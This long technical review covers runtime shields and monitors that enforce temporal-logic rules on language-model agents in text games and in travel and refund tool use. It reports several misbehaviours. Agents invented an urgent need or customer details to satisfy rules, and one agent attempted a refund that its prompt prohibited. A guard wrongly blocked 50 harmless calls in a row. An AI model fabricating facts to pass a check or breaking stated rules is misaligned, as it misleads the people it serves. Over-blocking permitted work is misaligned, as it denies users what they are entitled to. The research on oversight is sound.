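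The estimate reflects the agent's plans more than the game's behaviour. The game does not run during sampling, so the model writes all three moves without seeing the game's responses. A sample that opens the fridge, takes a potato and chops it would count as compliant even if the fridge were empty. Sampling also uses a temperature of 0.8, compared with 0.2 in play, which makes the sampled moves more random than the agent's actual moves.

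Three steps is also too short a horizon for the knife rule. When the agent is deciding whether to take the knife, each sample covers that move and the next two. The deadline comes two moves after that, so no sample can contain the violation. A sample can first contain it when the player has three steps left. That is just enough time to take an ingredient within reach, examine it as another rule requires, and cut it, but not enough if the potato is in the pantry.

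Sampling can also miss a risk by chance. If the agent has a 20% chance of breaking a rule, five samples will show no violation about a third of the time. Under a standard statistical bound, estimating the risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 185 samples, which is a lot of text to generate before each move in the kitchen game.

The published algorithm estimates the risk before the agent produces its actual move. If the risk is below the threshold, the algorithm sends the move to the game without checking it. A command to drop a carrot could therefore reach the game if none of the samples included it, although a one-step check would have caught it. The algorithm also doesn't check the replacement move after a reminder or a switch.

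Resampling compares the candidates, but it depends on at least one of them being good. If each of five independent candidates has a 50% chance of breaking a rule, all five will break it only about 3% of the time. At 90%, this rises to 59%. Resampling therefore works best against occasional mistakes and helps much less when a model has misunderstood the rule, because the model will probably make the same mistake in every sample.

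### The rules and the results

The TextWorld games took place in a single room, the kitchen, where the agent had to find four or five ingredients, cut them, prepare a meal and eat it. Alamdari and colleagues simplified the rules for the other two environments but mention no change for TextWorld, so its agents probably had the same four rules as in the audit. If so, the ban on leaving the kitchen would have mattered little, because there was no other room.

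In ScienceWorld, the agent had to mix paints to produce a target colour, under eight rules. The rules about going through opened doors, looking around after entering a room and not looking around twice in a row were the same as in the audit. The list of permitted rooms now also included the art studio. The other four rules were new:

- After picking up an object, look around or look at the object on the next step.
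- After pouring, mixing or dunking, look around or look at the object on the next step.
- Do not pick up, pour or dunk the yellow paint.
- Focus only on the green paint.

Most of the eight rules concern the next step, so a three-step prediction suits them better than it suits the knife rule. Two of them also conflict once the agent opens the bedroom door. Opening it breaks no rule, but on the next step the agent must either enter a forbidden room or break the rule about going through opened doors. A one-step check would therefore permit opening the door, while a shield with information about where the door leads would forbid it. TRAC might forbid it too, because a sample that includes opening the door will also include the violation one step later.

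The paint rule requires more planning. Green paint is a mixture of blue and yellow, and the agent may not pick up or pour the yellow, so it presumably has to bring the blue paint to the yellow. The agent would not learn this from having the wrong move blocked or from being reminded that the move is forbidden.

The third environment was a smaller version of the Trucks delivery problem, with five packages. Its rules set the order of some deliveries and required packages to be loaded from back to front and unloaded from front to back. The strictest rule allowed loading only in the area nearest the door, while two weaker rules allowed loading in the nearest two areas and the nearest three. Loading a package into the second area broke only the strictest of these loading limits, and loading it into the fourth broke all three.

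Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times and compared it with an agent that had no intervention but was given all the rules in plain English at every step and told to follow them. Any improvement is therefore measured against the usual method of putting the rules in the prompt.

| Environment | Task | Effect on violations | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Cook a meal with four or five ingredients | At least one intervention lowered the rate for every model | No significant loss |
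| ScienceWorld | Mix paint to a target colour | At least one intervention lowered the rate for every model | No significant loss |
| Trucks | Deliver five packages | At least one intervention lowered the rate for every model | No significant loss |

The size of the reduction varied by model and environment. Alamdari and colleagues measured violations using the resetting version of TRAC with perfect labels, so the scores don't depend on how well a language model interprets the game, but the quirks of the reset described earlier still affect them.

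A reduction from at least one of three methods is weaker evidence than a reduction from a method chosen in advance. If the interventions did nothing, at least one of the three would still beat the baseline by chance about three times in four. At least one did so for every model in every environment, which makes chance a less likely explanation but does not show that any one method works reliably. Reliability matters because a developer has to choose an intervention before knowing which one will suit the model and the rules.

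The reward result is encouraging, particularly for switching, because the substitute model does not know the task and could comply with most rules by choosing harmless but useless actions. The agents still made progress, which suggests that TRAC did not hand over control so often that the task stalled. However, 40 runs may be too few to detect a moderate loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the agent finished the meal, a rate near 50% would have an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in either direction.

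The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the logic. The reminder is plain text, and the formula determines when the agent sees it and which rule it mentions. A fair control would repeat all the rules with the same urgent wording at every step, or at random steps. For resampling, the control would be a language model that picks the best of five moves after reading the English rules. Alamdari and colleagues tested neither control. Their audit gives some reason to expect the formula to choose better, since language-model judges were worse than progression at applying the same kind of rule, but choosing between five moves is easier than marking a whole log.

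Alamdari and colleagues deliberately chose models capable enough to follow the task but not so capable that violations would be rare. Stronger models would probably break such short rules less often, so the interventions would have less to improve. *Auditing, Monitoring, and Intervention for Compliance of Advanced AI Systems*, a 2025 workshop version of the research by Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, had already reported lower violation rates.

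### Lower risk without a guarantee

TRAC lowers the rate of violations but does not prevent all of them. The samples may miss a risk, the labels may be wrong, and the replacement move may itself break a rule. The soundness proof for the basic version of TRAC does not cover predictions about what a language model will do next.

Better statistics would make the estimate more reliable. *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a system for household agents and self-driving vehicles that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system can stop the agent, ask the user, or have a language model reassess the situation. The calculation comes with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning the estimate is very likely to be close to the true probability. This is more than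 TRAC's plain sampling offers, but it guarantees only the accuracy of the estimate. If an agent's risk is accurately measured at 5% and the threshold is higher, the agent will still break the rule about one time in twenty.

A program could combine exact checks with sampling. Before sending a move, it could label the command, progress the formulas through it, and reject the move if any formula became false. For a rule such as "do not drop anything", this check would need no model of the game, because the command itself shows the violation. It would also take far less computation than sampling three moves ahead. The program could then use sampling mainly for rules such as the knife deadline, where the mistake comes several moves before the violation. The sampling horizon would need to be at least as long as the deadline. For the knife rule, that means five moves, the one that takes the knife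 and the four that follow.

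## Shields for text agents that book travel and handle refunds

Like text-based game agents, agents that book flights, process refunds and help customers act through text, one step at a time, under written rules. They do this by calling software tools, each with a fixed name and a list of arguments. Researchers have tested strict enforcement on these agents with recent models, whereas TRAC only lowered the rate of violations. The two most advanced systems are MENTOR and Agent-C. MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues published in October 2026, combines a shield with advice about what to do next. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (December 2025), uses a logic solver to check each tool call while the language model is generating it.

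### Rules for a business trip

MENTOR's running example is a company travel manual. An employee asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It permits business class only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is left. In the notation used so far, the two rules about distance and the request itself become:

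```
(NOT (book-train OR book-flight)) WEAK UNTIL check-distance
ALWAYS (distance-under-500 IMPLIES ALWAYS NOT book-flight)
EVENTUALLY (train-confirmed OR flight-confirmed)
```

The first formula has the same form as the rule about chopping before frying. The third is a goal. Without it, an agent could check the distance and then stop without breaking any rule. A failed booking attempt does not satisfy the goal. If the manual lets the agent give up under some condition, the formula has to list that condition as an alternative.

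MENTOR keeps a separate copy of the formulas for each route. Checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago therefore does not permit a booking to Montreal, and a ban on flights for one short route does not apply to the others.

Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into formulas before the agent starts work. During the task, a second language model turns the employee's request into a structured record (Toronto, Chicago, business class, not urgent) and matches each free-text reply from a tool to one of a few fixed labels, such as "500 km or more".

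### A graph of what is still owed

Like the classical shield, MENTOR treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment. Each vertex of the game graph holds the residual formulas. A call that breaks a rule leads to a dead end. The "done" call, which ends the session, leads to success only if no goal is outstanding.

At each of the agent's vertices, MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It marks a call as progressing if it brings an outstanding goal closer. For the three formulas above, the marks work out as follows:

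| Situation | What the formulas still require | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance unknown | a distance check before booking, and a confirmed booking | book train, book flight, done | check distance |
| Under 500 km | no flight, and a confirmed booking | book flight, done | book train |
| 500 km or more | a confirmed booking | done | book train, book flight |
| 500 km or more, booking confirmed | nothing further | none | done |

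The agent may make any call that is not unsafe, even a useless one such as checking the distance again. To get the task finished, MENTOR adds advice based on the progressing marks and rejects "done" while the booking is outstanding. An airline might never confirm a booking, so MENTOR does not reject "done" indefinitely. In the main tests, it let the agent finish after 25 calls even if a goal was still open.

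### Checking what a call contains

Suppose the distance check returns 700 km. Booking a flight now counts as progress, but the employee has asked for business class without an urgent reason. LTL propositions are only true or false, so they cannot express a rule about a price, date or name that can take endlessly many values. MENTOR puts such rules in separate constraints on the arguments of a call:

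```
class = business IMPLIES (urgent-reason AND no-economy-seat)
```

An SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying formulas about numbers and text, handles these constraints. If a call violates one, the solver searches for arguments that would comply. Here it finds economy class, so MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy.

Agents sometimes invent facts to satisfy a rule. In the benchmark's version of this task, the booking tool rejects business class with a message saying that it requires an urgent need, and unshielded agents often made one up. MENTOR usually avoided this by suggesting economy class before the agent saw that message. In the one run where the agent claimed an urgent need anyway, MENTOR blocked the booking because the employee had never mentioned one.

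Ignoring arguments can also make an evaluation misleading. SOP-Bench, a benchmark of business procedures, does not check arguments when scoring runs. In 68% of the patient-intake runs it scored as passes for an unshielded Qwen3 8B, the agent had registered a patient with details that did not match its own lookups. With MENTOR's advice, none of the passed runs had this error. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results for this reason.

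### Advice in words or in probabilities

MENTOR has two ways to influence the agent. One of them, the prompt shield, adds text to the tool's reply. After a blocked call, the agent reads which rule it broke and receives a specific call to make instead, such as checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago. After a permitted call, it receives a reminder of any outstanding goals.

The token shield changes the probabilities with which the model chooses its next token, a word or part of a word. This requires access to those probabilities, so Anand and colleagues used it only with open-weight models. For a token with probability p, the new weight is:

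```
0            if the token can lead only to unsafe calls
p + 0.5 × b  if the token continues a progressing call
p            otherwise
```

The counter b starts at 1 and grows with each step on which the agent does not make the progressing call. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose that, before the distance check, a model gives "book" a probability of 90%, "check" 5% and other safe openings 5%. Both booking tools are unsafe, so the shield lowers the weight of "book" to 0 and raises that of "check" to 0.55. After rescaling, "check" has a probability of about 92%. Masking "book" without boosting "check" would have given "check" a probability of 50%. *Follow the STARs* (2025) had introduced this kind of shield for agents that learn from rewards.

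The token shield handles each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of individually acceptable values could get through. MENTOR therefore checks the complete call again before running it.

### Results on procedural tasks

Most of the tests used the benchmark introduced in *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which turns written manuals into tasks with automatic checks on the agent's sequence of tool calls. GPT 5.4 wrote the checks, and a solver compared them with a separately generated model of the same rules. The MENTOR and MANTRA teams overlap, but the checks and MENTOR's formulas were produced separately, so MENTOR can lose points when its formulas misstate the manual.

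A run passes only if it makes the required calls and no forbidden ones, so the score reflects both compliance and task completion. The table gives the percentage of tasks that an agent passed in all five runs.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Doctor in a video game | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
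| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

Each figure has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance, but results were better with the shield in all eight comparisons.

Some of the gain from MENTOR is in consistency. In the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 67% of individual runs with or without MENTOR, but the share of tasks it passed every time rose by nine points with MENTOR. The share of tasks passed at least once in five runs fell in five of the eight comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini had the largest drop, from 95% to 86%, as the video-game doctor. A wrong formula or label may have blocked the correct route on a few tasks every time.

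Small models gained the most. With the prompt shield, Qwen3 8B matched or beat both unshielded commercial models in all four domains. On the bank tasks of AgentOrca, a benchmark from a different group, Qwen3 8B rose from 37% to 80%, while the newer Qwen3.6 27B rose from 82% to 90%.

Whether the prompt shield or the token shield worked better depended on the model. In the video-game domain, Llama 3.1 8B passed 42% of tasks with the token shield but only 9% with the prompt shield, because it often did not follow the advice. Qwen3 8B passed 37% with the token shield and 77% with the prompt shield.

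### What happens when a guard only blocks

Anand and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, a system that blocks calls using fixed rules but does not suggest alternatives. They wrote its rules with MENTOR's translation process. On the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, and five runs ended without a flight. DynaGuard, a language-model judge, did worse on another task. It blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the agent to get the user's confirmation first.

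With Qwen3.6 as the agent, however, AgentSpec passed 84% of individual runs in company operations, compared with 79% for MENTOR's prompt shield. With the same agent, MENTOR led by 77% to 66% in the video-game domain. Nobody tested MENTOR without its advice, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of advice.

In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested GPT 5.4 on customer-service tasks. In the airline domain, a code-based guard raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where the agent had to refuse a request, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change.

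Their own system, PolicyGuide, represents a policy as a graph of steps. A language model tracks each request through the graph and gives the agent the next unmet step. On telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 alone completed 19% of tasks in all four runs. Adding a guard that checked only data-changing calls and explained its refusals raised this to 20%, while PolicyGuide raised it to 61%. On airline and retail tasks, the guard and PolicyGuide were within four points of each other. Over half of the telecom policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with fewer than 5% in the other two domains. Many telecom steps are also instructions to the customer, which a guard limited to data-changing calls cannot check.

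Useful advice does not require LTL, since PolicyGuide does not use it, but it does seem to require something outside the agent to track progress. When Kang and colleagues removed the tracker and put the same graph in the agent's prompt, the telecom score on a smaller set of tasks fell from 67.5% to 32.5%. On retail tasks, the agent scored 35% with the graph in its prompt and 57.5% with no graph.

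Even an explained refusal may not help a weak agent. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models with a language-model verifier that gave reasons for its rejections. In one retail setting, the verifier stopped 94% of forbidden calls, but no configuration in either domain completed more than about 5% of its tasks without a violation. The agents often made up customer details instead of asking for them. The verifier also let a call through after three rejections, so enforcement was not strict. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

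### Agent-C: a solver that checks each call

Agent-C has its own rule language, with patterns such as Before, After and Forall, which it translates into first-order logic. Unlike LTL, this logic can refer to individual customers and orders. In simplified form, its rule about access to orders is:

```
for every step t at which the agent opens an order,
there is an earlier step s at which it looked up a customer,
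and the customer found at s owns the order opened at t
```

A single proposition such as customer-is-authenticated would miss the last condition. A customer could prove their identity and then read someone else's order.

Rules can also refer to facts in the company's database. For example, refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card:

```
payment-method-same(order, payment) OR contains(payment, "gift_card")
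```

In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

Each call goes through the following steps:

1. The model generates a tool name and arguments in a fixed format.
2. The solver checks whether the calls so far and the proposed call leave any continuation that would satisfy the rules.
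3. If such a continuation exists, the call runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. An open-weight model goes back only as far as the tool name, while a commercial model has to be prompted again.
4. After a set number of failures, Agent-C makes a harmless call that records an error, so the agent can take it into account on its next turn.

This check would catch a contradiction between a goal and a prohibition before the first call, which progression can miss. Like progression, though, it treats some continuations as possible that the real system might reject.

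The researchers prove that every session that ends normally complies with the rules. The proof excludes sessions that end in an error state because a required call is still missing. The language has no NEXT operator, so it cannot express the kitchen rules about examining an item on the next step or cutting something within four steps. The researchers say they could add the operator.

### A perfect score against its own rules

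The tests used 165 ordinary retail and airline tasks with a simulated customer, plus 34 in which the customer tried to obtain something forbidden. Conformance is the percentage of tasks without a violation. Utility is the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Agent-C |
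|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformance, overall | 77.4% | 100% | 83.7% | 100% |
| Conformance, ordinary retail tasks | 93.0% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Conformance, hostile retail customers | 23.5% | 100% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Utility, overall | 71.8% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The study measures conformance against the same formal rules that Agent-C enforces, so the 100% scores show that the enforcement worked as designed, not that the rules match the written policy. For example, the policy's gift-card rule requires an existing card, but the formula accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool or another rule checked that the card existed, a refund to a non-existent card would still count as compliant.

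Utility is better evidence because the benchmark's own test decides whether the agent completed the task, but the gains are small. The overall utility figures also do not match the separate retail and airline results, which, weighted by number of tasks, average 66.1% and 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain may come from the definition of utility, which gives an unguarded agent no credit for completing a task if it breaks a rule on the way. Higher utility therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent completed more tasks, but it does suggest that strict enforcement did not make these models much less useful.

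The differences were larger for open-weight models. On ordinary retail tasks, Qwen3 32B had a utility of 25.5% alone, 37.4% with AgentSpec, 53.3% with Agent-C and 9.6% with DynaGuard. On airline tasks, utility was slightly higher with AgentSpec (38.7%) than with Agent-C (35.8%).

### What would carry over to a text-based game

None of these studies used a game with typed commands, so any conclusion about such games is an inference. The closest case is the video-game domain in *MANTRA*, which takes its rules from a fan wiki for Sneaky Sasquatch. In this game, the player can work as a doctor, and the agent treats patients through tool calls. In one task, a patient needs food that contains magnesium, and the agent must check the inventory before giving any. Llama 3.1 8B offered milk without checking, did not follow the prompt shield's guidance and left the patient untreated. The token shield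 prevented the premature offer and made the inventory check more likely. The agent then found cheese in the inventory and treated the patient.

The inventory rule is an ordering rule, like the one about chopping and frying, so the logic should transfer easily. In a choice-based game, much of the interface should transfer too, because a listed command such as "cook potato with stove" is easy to convert to a tool name and arguments. If the agent types commands freely, the token shield would have the same trouble with paraphrases as any other shield.

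The game's replies would probably cause more trouble. A booking tool returns structured data or a short text that fits one of a few labels, but a room description can contain several new facts, including some about objects not named in the command. Agent-C can also check the company's database to see who owns an order, whereas a player usually cannot read the game's hidden state.

MENTOR's graph would also handle the knife rule poorly, because it is built from the written rules and does not include where things are. If the command itself counts as cutting, MENTOR would miss the trap when the potato is in the pantry, just as a one-step check does. If only a successful cut counts, the graph would allow for every attempt failing until the deadline passed, so MENTOR would forbid the knife even with a potato on the counter, unless the designer added information about when cutting succeeds.

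## What wrong translations and misread game states cost

MENTOR and Agent-C enforce a wrong formula as strictly as a right one. A translation error occurs when a formula does not match its English rule. A labelling error occurs when the labelling function marks a proposition wrongly, which can happen even if the formula is right. Either error can make a shield block good moves or allow bad ones.

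### Translating recipes

Tuli and colleagues ran the only test of automatic translation on text from a game. Their agent, LTL-GATA, got its formulas from a hand-written parser, but in a side experiment they gave GPT-3 six worked examples and asked it to translate 234 TextWorld observations. Da Vinci, the most powerful version, reproduced the reference formula exactly in 93.2% of cases. Another 5.6% of its answers differed only in brackets or spaces, and 1.3% (three cases) were wrong. Ada, the fastest version, got every case wrong. Given a recipe for banana, hot pepper and potato, it produced the propositions banana-is-frozen and zucchini-fry-player.

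Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, print the whole prompt, which shows how easy the task was. All six examples are recipes that begin with the same sentence from the cookbook, list ingredients and directions, and end with "prepare meal". Each formula consists of EVENTUALLY clauses joined by AND, so the model mostly had to copy food names and cutting methods into the right slots. Da Vinci handled words that the examples lacked, such as "carrot" and "grilled", and translated a recipe with ten clauses correctly. But no example contains NEXT, UNTIL or NOT, so the test shows little about whether a model can choose the right operator.

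The reference formulas in the prompt also stop one step too early, at meal-in-player, whereas LTL-GATA's own recipe formulas go on to require meal-is-consumed. An agent that followed one of Da Vinci's "exactly correct" formulas could prepare the meal and complete its instruction, but fail the game because it never ate.

### Which potato, and which cut?

More recent research on English-to-LTL translation splits the task into three steps:

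```
English:     Never slice the red potato.
Lifting:     Never prop1.
Translation: ALWAYS NOT prop1
Grounding:   ALWAYS NOT slice(red-potato)
```

Lifting replaces each phrase that describes a fact or action with a placeholder. Translation finds the logical form. Grounding links each placeholder to something the game can label. Two well-known systems from 2023 left out grounding. NL2TL used GPT-3.5 for lifting and a smaller trained model for translation. nl2spec assumed the user already had a dictionary linking phrases to propositions, and it let a person check the result.

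Systems that translate natural language into temporal logic often report accuracies above 90%, but usually for formulas that still contain placeholders. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores each step separately. It has thousands of sentences about a warehouse, a rescue operation and traffic lights, generated from 43 templates. Existing systems reliably handled lifting (replacing phrases with placeholders) and translation, but struggled with grounding (matching phrases to objects in the environment). For example, a system has to work out that "the glass for alcoholic beverage" is the object that the warehouse lists as wine_glass.

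A cooking game has the same difficulty. "Cut up the potato" could mean chop, slice or dice, which TextWorld treats as three different actions, and there may be a red potato and a purple one. A score for lifted formulas would count all six readings as correct.

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a later system from the same team, treats grounding as a multiple-choice question. A small language model picks an action from a list of those that exist in the environment, then picks each object from a list of the right type. Suppose a kitchen game had an action put(item, place), with 30 items and 15 places. Choosing the item and place together would mean picking from 450 combinations, but choosing them separately would mean picking from 30 and then from 15. In the team's tests, 95.5% of the final formulas were logically equivalent to the reference, 1.4 times the best earlier result.

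That is accurate enough for a short list of rules but not for a long one. If each formula independently had a 95.5% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 83% for the four TextWorld rules from the TRAC audit and only 29% for the 27 rules of the Trucks delivery problem.

GinSign also defines grounding so that every phrase receives some match, which is a problem when the right proposition does not exist. For example, GATA's original data had no way to record that the player had examined the cookbook. A translator that must choose from the available propositions would attach the instruction to some other fact, and the resulting formula would look normal.

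One remedy is to have a person resolve uncertain translations. ConformalNL2LTL, which English and colleagues describe alongside their benchmark, builds a formula piece by piece and uses conformal prediction to measure its confidence in each piece. When confidence falls below a threshold the user chooses, it hands the decision to a person. This works better for a game's standing rules, which someone can settle before play begins, than for a recipe, which the agent discovers mid-game.

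Results for other formal languages are much worse. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases correctly into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. A PDDL description can include what every action requires and changes, so it is usually harder to write than a one-line rule. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for most of their survey's main claims as very weak, since each rests on one or two studies. They warn more generally that models often produce formulas with valid syntax but the wrong meaning, which a syntax checker will accept. This warning applies to LTL too.

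### Four wrong rules and the plays that expose them

Anand and colleagues say that people, even experts, also find it difficult to formalize rules, and they cite two studies. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023) examined misconceptions about LTL. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) ran a controlled experiment on how easy compliance rules are to understand in LTL and two other notations.

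The four kitchen rules below show how such mistakes affect a game. Each rule has a short play that gives different results under the intended formula and the written one.

**"After taking an item, examine it on the next step," without NEXT**

```
intended: ALWAYS (take-item IMPLIES NEXT examine-item)
written:  ALWAYS (take-item IMPLIES examine-item)
```

The play "take potato, examine potato" follows the rule, but the written formula requires the player to take and examine the potato in the same step. No single command does both, so the first move violates the formula. A shield would wrongly block every command that takes something. The agent could still make other legal moves, such as opening the fridge, but it could never pick up an ingredient. This mistake is easy to find because it appears in the first test game.

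**"Do not open the fridge until you have the knife," with UNTIL**

```
intended: (NOT open-fridge) WEAK UNTIL take-knife
written:  (NOT open-fridge) UNTIL take-knife
```

In the play described earlier, the recipe involves no cutting, and the player cooks the meal without touching the fridge or the knife. This play violates only the written formula.

The effect during the game depends on the shield. A shield that enforces only prohibitions would block only opening the fridge. One that also pursues unmet goals, as MENTOR does, would count taking the knife as an unmet goal and push the agent to pick it up. If the kitchen also had the rule about cutting something within four steps of taking the knife, the agent would then have to cut an ingredient that the recipe requires whole.

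Now suppose the user also bans the knife altogether. The player can obey the ban and the intended rule by leaving the knife and the fridge alone, but no play satisfies the ban and the written formula together. A solver that looks for a compliant continuation, like Agent-C's, would therefore reject every move, starting with the first.

**"Once you have used the stove, do not leave the kitchen," with a trigger that never occurs**

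```
intended: ALWAYS (fry-item IMPLIES ALWAYS NOT leave-kitchen)
written:  ALWAYS (stove-is-on IMPLIES ALWAYS NOT leave-kitchen)
```

Suppose frying takes a single command and the game never records that the stove is on. The player enters "fry potato", then "go to corridor". An IMPLIES formula is true whenever its left side is false, so the player never breaks the written rule, and the shield wrongly lets the player leave.

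A misplaced bracket can have the same effect. If the examining rule became (ALWAYS take-item) IMPLIES NEXT examine-item, it would apply only to a player who took something on every move. The first time the player did anything else, the monitor would mark the rule as permanently satisfied.

This kind of mistake is the hardest to notice, because the logs show perfect compliance. A simple check is to count how often each rule's trigger became true during testing. If the agent fried something in 50 test games and the trigger never became true, the formula is probably wrong.

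**"Do not cut the potato," applied to everything**

```
intended: ALWAYS NOT cut-potato
written:  ALWAYS NOT cut
```

Suppose the recipe calls for a sliced carrot and a whole fried potato, and the kitchen has the four-step knife rule. The play "take knife, examine knife, take carrot, examine carrot, slice carrot" complies with the intended rules. A shield that checks the written formula one step at a time would permit the first four moves and then reject the fifth, because it cuts something. It would also reject every other move, because the deadline for cutting has arrived, so the agent would have no legal move left.

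A shield that looked further ahead would forbid the knife from the start, so the agent would still have legal moves but could never finish the recipe. MENTOR keeps a separate copy of each rule for each travel route to prevent this kind of overreach. The kitchen equivalent is a separate copy for each ingredient.

### How labelling errors add up

A correct formula still depends on correct labels, and a long game gives the labelling function many chances to make a mistake. Take the rule "do not drop anything", and suppose that at each step the labelling function has a 2% chance of reporting a drop that did not happen. That is close to the overall error rate of the better labelling models in TRAC's TextWorld test, although their errors would not all be of this kind. If the errors are independent, then:

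```
chance of no false alarm in n steps = (1 − error rate)^n
40 steps:  0.98^40  ≈ 45%
100 steps: 0.98^100 ≈ 13%
```

More than half of all 40-step plays would therefore contain at least one false alarm, even if the agent never dropped anything. If a second ban, such as "do not leave the kitchen", had the same error rate, only about 20% of 40-step plays would be free of false alarms. For 95% of plays to be free of false alarms with just one rule, the labelling function could make this mistake at most about once in 780 steps.

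Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a sentence will probably misread it every time the game prints it. False alarms would then cluster in some games, and more games would have none than if errors were independent.

The labelling function can raise a false alarm on any step, but it can miss a drop only when the player drops something. If it has a 2% chance of missing each drop, a longer game doesn't increase the risk of a miss unless the player drops more things.

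Goals and ordering rules can also fail permanently after a single error. If the labelling function wrongly marks the potato as chopped, progression removes both the goal of chopping it and the ban on frying it unchopped. The agent could then fry the potato whole without violating the remaining formula.

The damage from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If the player drops something at step 30, there is a 44% chance that a false alarm has already occurred, and a monitor without a reset would then never report the real violation. A system that ended the game at the first reported violation, as LTL-GATA does, would cut short 55% of 40-step plays that contain no violation. A false alarm does less damage in a shield that labels each command before running it. The shield rejects a harmless command, but the formula stays intact and the agent can try something else.

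With TRAC's reset, the monitor raises an average of 0.8 false alarms in 40 steps instead of reaching one permanent verdict, and it can still catch the real drop at step 30. But the reset repairs only the formula. If the agent's belief graph wrongly records that the potato is sliced, and the rule is ALWAYS NOT potato-is-sliced, the restored formula becomes false again at every step until the graph changes.

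If two labelling models made independent errors, requiring both to report a drop would cut the chance of a false report from 2% to 0.04% per step, and about 98% of 40-step plays would have no false alarm. It would also roughly double the chance of missing a real drop, to 4%. In practice, two language models may well mislabel the same sentence, so the benefit would be smaller.

In MENTOR's tests in the video-game doctor domain, a shield that misread the game state was much worse than no shield. With Qwen3 8B as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the agent passed 80% of tasks in all three runs. With GPT-4.1 mini as the labelling model, it passed 70%. With any of five open-weight labelling models that had no special training, it passed between 2% and 7%. Without a shield, the same agent passed 33% of tasks in all five runs, which is a stricter test than passing in all three.

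In the retail domain, by contrast, the choice of labelling model made little difference, and the agent passed between 35% and 44% of tasks with each one. A small model was enough to fix the problem in the doctor domain. Anand and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4.1's labels, without using examples from the domains they tested it on. With this model, the agent passed 68% of the doctor tasks.

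### Testing a formula before play

The four short plays above are test cases, and MENTOR generates test cases like them automatically. Three language-model agents turn a manual into formulas:

1. A translator reads the manual and writes the formulas.
2. An evaluator reads the same manual, writes example sequences of tool calls and results, and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. An ordinary program applies the formulas to the examples and lists every disagreement.
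4. The translator corrects its formulas or contests the label, citing the manual. A third agent, the orchestrator, settles any disputes that remain.

The loop ends when the formulas and the labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

This would catch the missing NEXT as soon as the evaluator wrote an example in which someone takes and then examines an item, but it would catch the wrong UNTIL only if the evaluator thought of a game in which nobody needs the knife. Benchmarks like VLTL-Bench, which supplies one good and one bad trace for each formula, have the same weakness. A good trace in which the player eventually takes the knife satisfies both UNTIL and WEAK UNTIL.

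The translator and the evaluator may also agree because they have misread the manual in the same way. Anand and colleagues accept that success in the loop is only some evidence that a specification is correct, especially when a rule is ambiguous. A user could reduce this risk by getting two separate translations and asking a solver for a play that one allows and the other forbids. The user would then only have to say whether that play should be allowed, which is easier than reading a formula. This would not help if both translations contained the same mistake.

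The loop needs a strong model. Anand and colleagues had several models write the specification for the company-operations domain and then measured how often shielded agents passed a task in all three runs:

| Model that wrote the specification | Qwen3 8B as agent | Gemma 4 as agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 68% |
| Qwen3.8 | 34% | 55% |

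The standard errors are about 6 or 7 points, so the top two models are effectively tied, but Qwen3 8B did much worse with specifications from the other two. In the study's main results, Qwen3 8B passed all five runs on 45% of these tasks without a shield, so the weaker specifications seem to have made it worse. But a second table in the same study gives the unshielded figure as 28%, so this is uncertain. In the retail domain the order changed, and Claude Sonnet's specification gave Qwen3 8B its best result of the four.

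*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tested automatic translation without a loop for its system, Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules for the retail tasks from the English policy. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, these rules gave 100% conformance and 42.11% utility, the same as the hand-written rules. Claude tended to add unnecessary checks, but the rules for other tools already covered them, which may explain why they did no harm.

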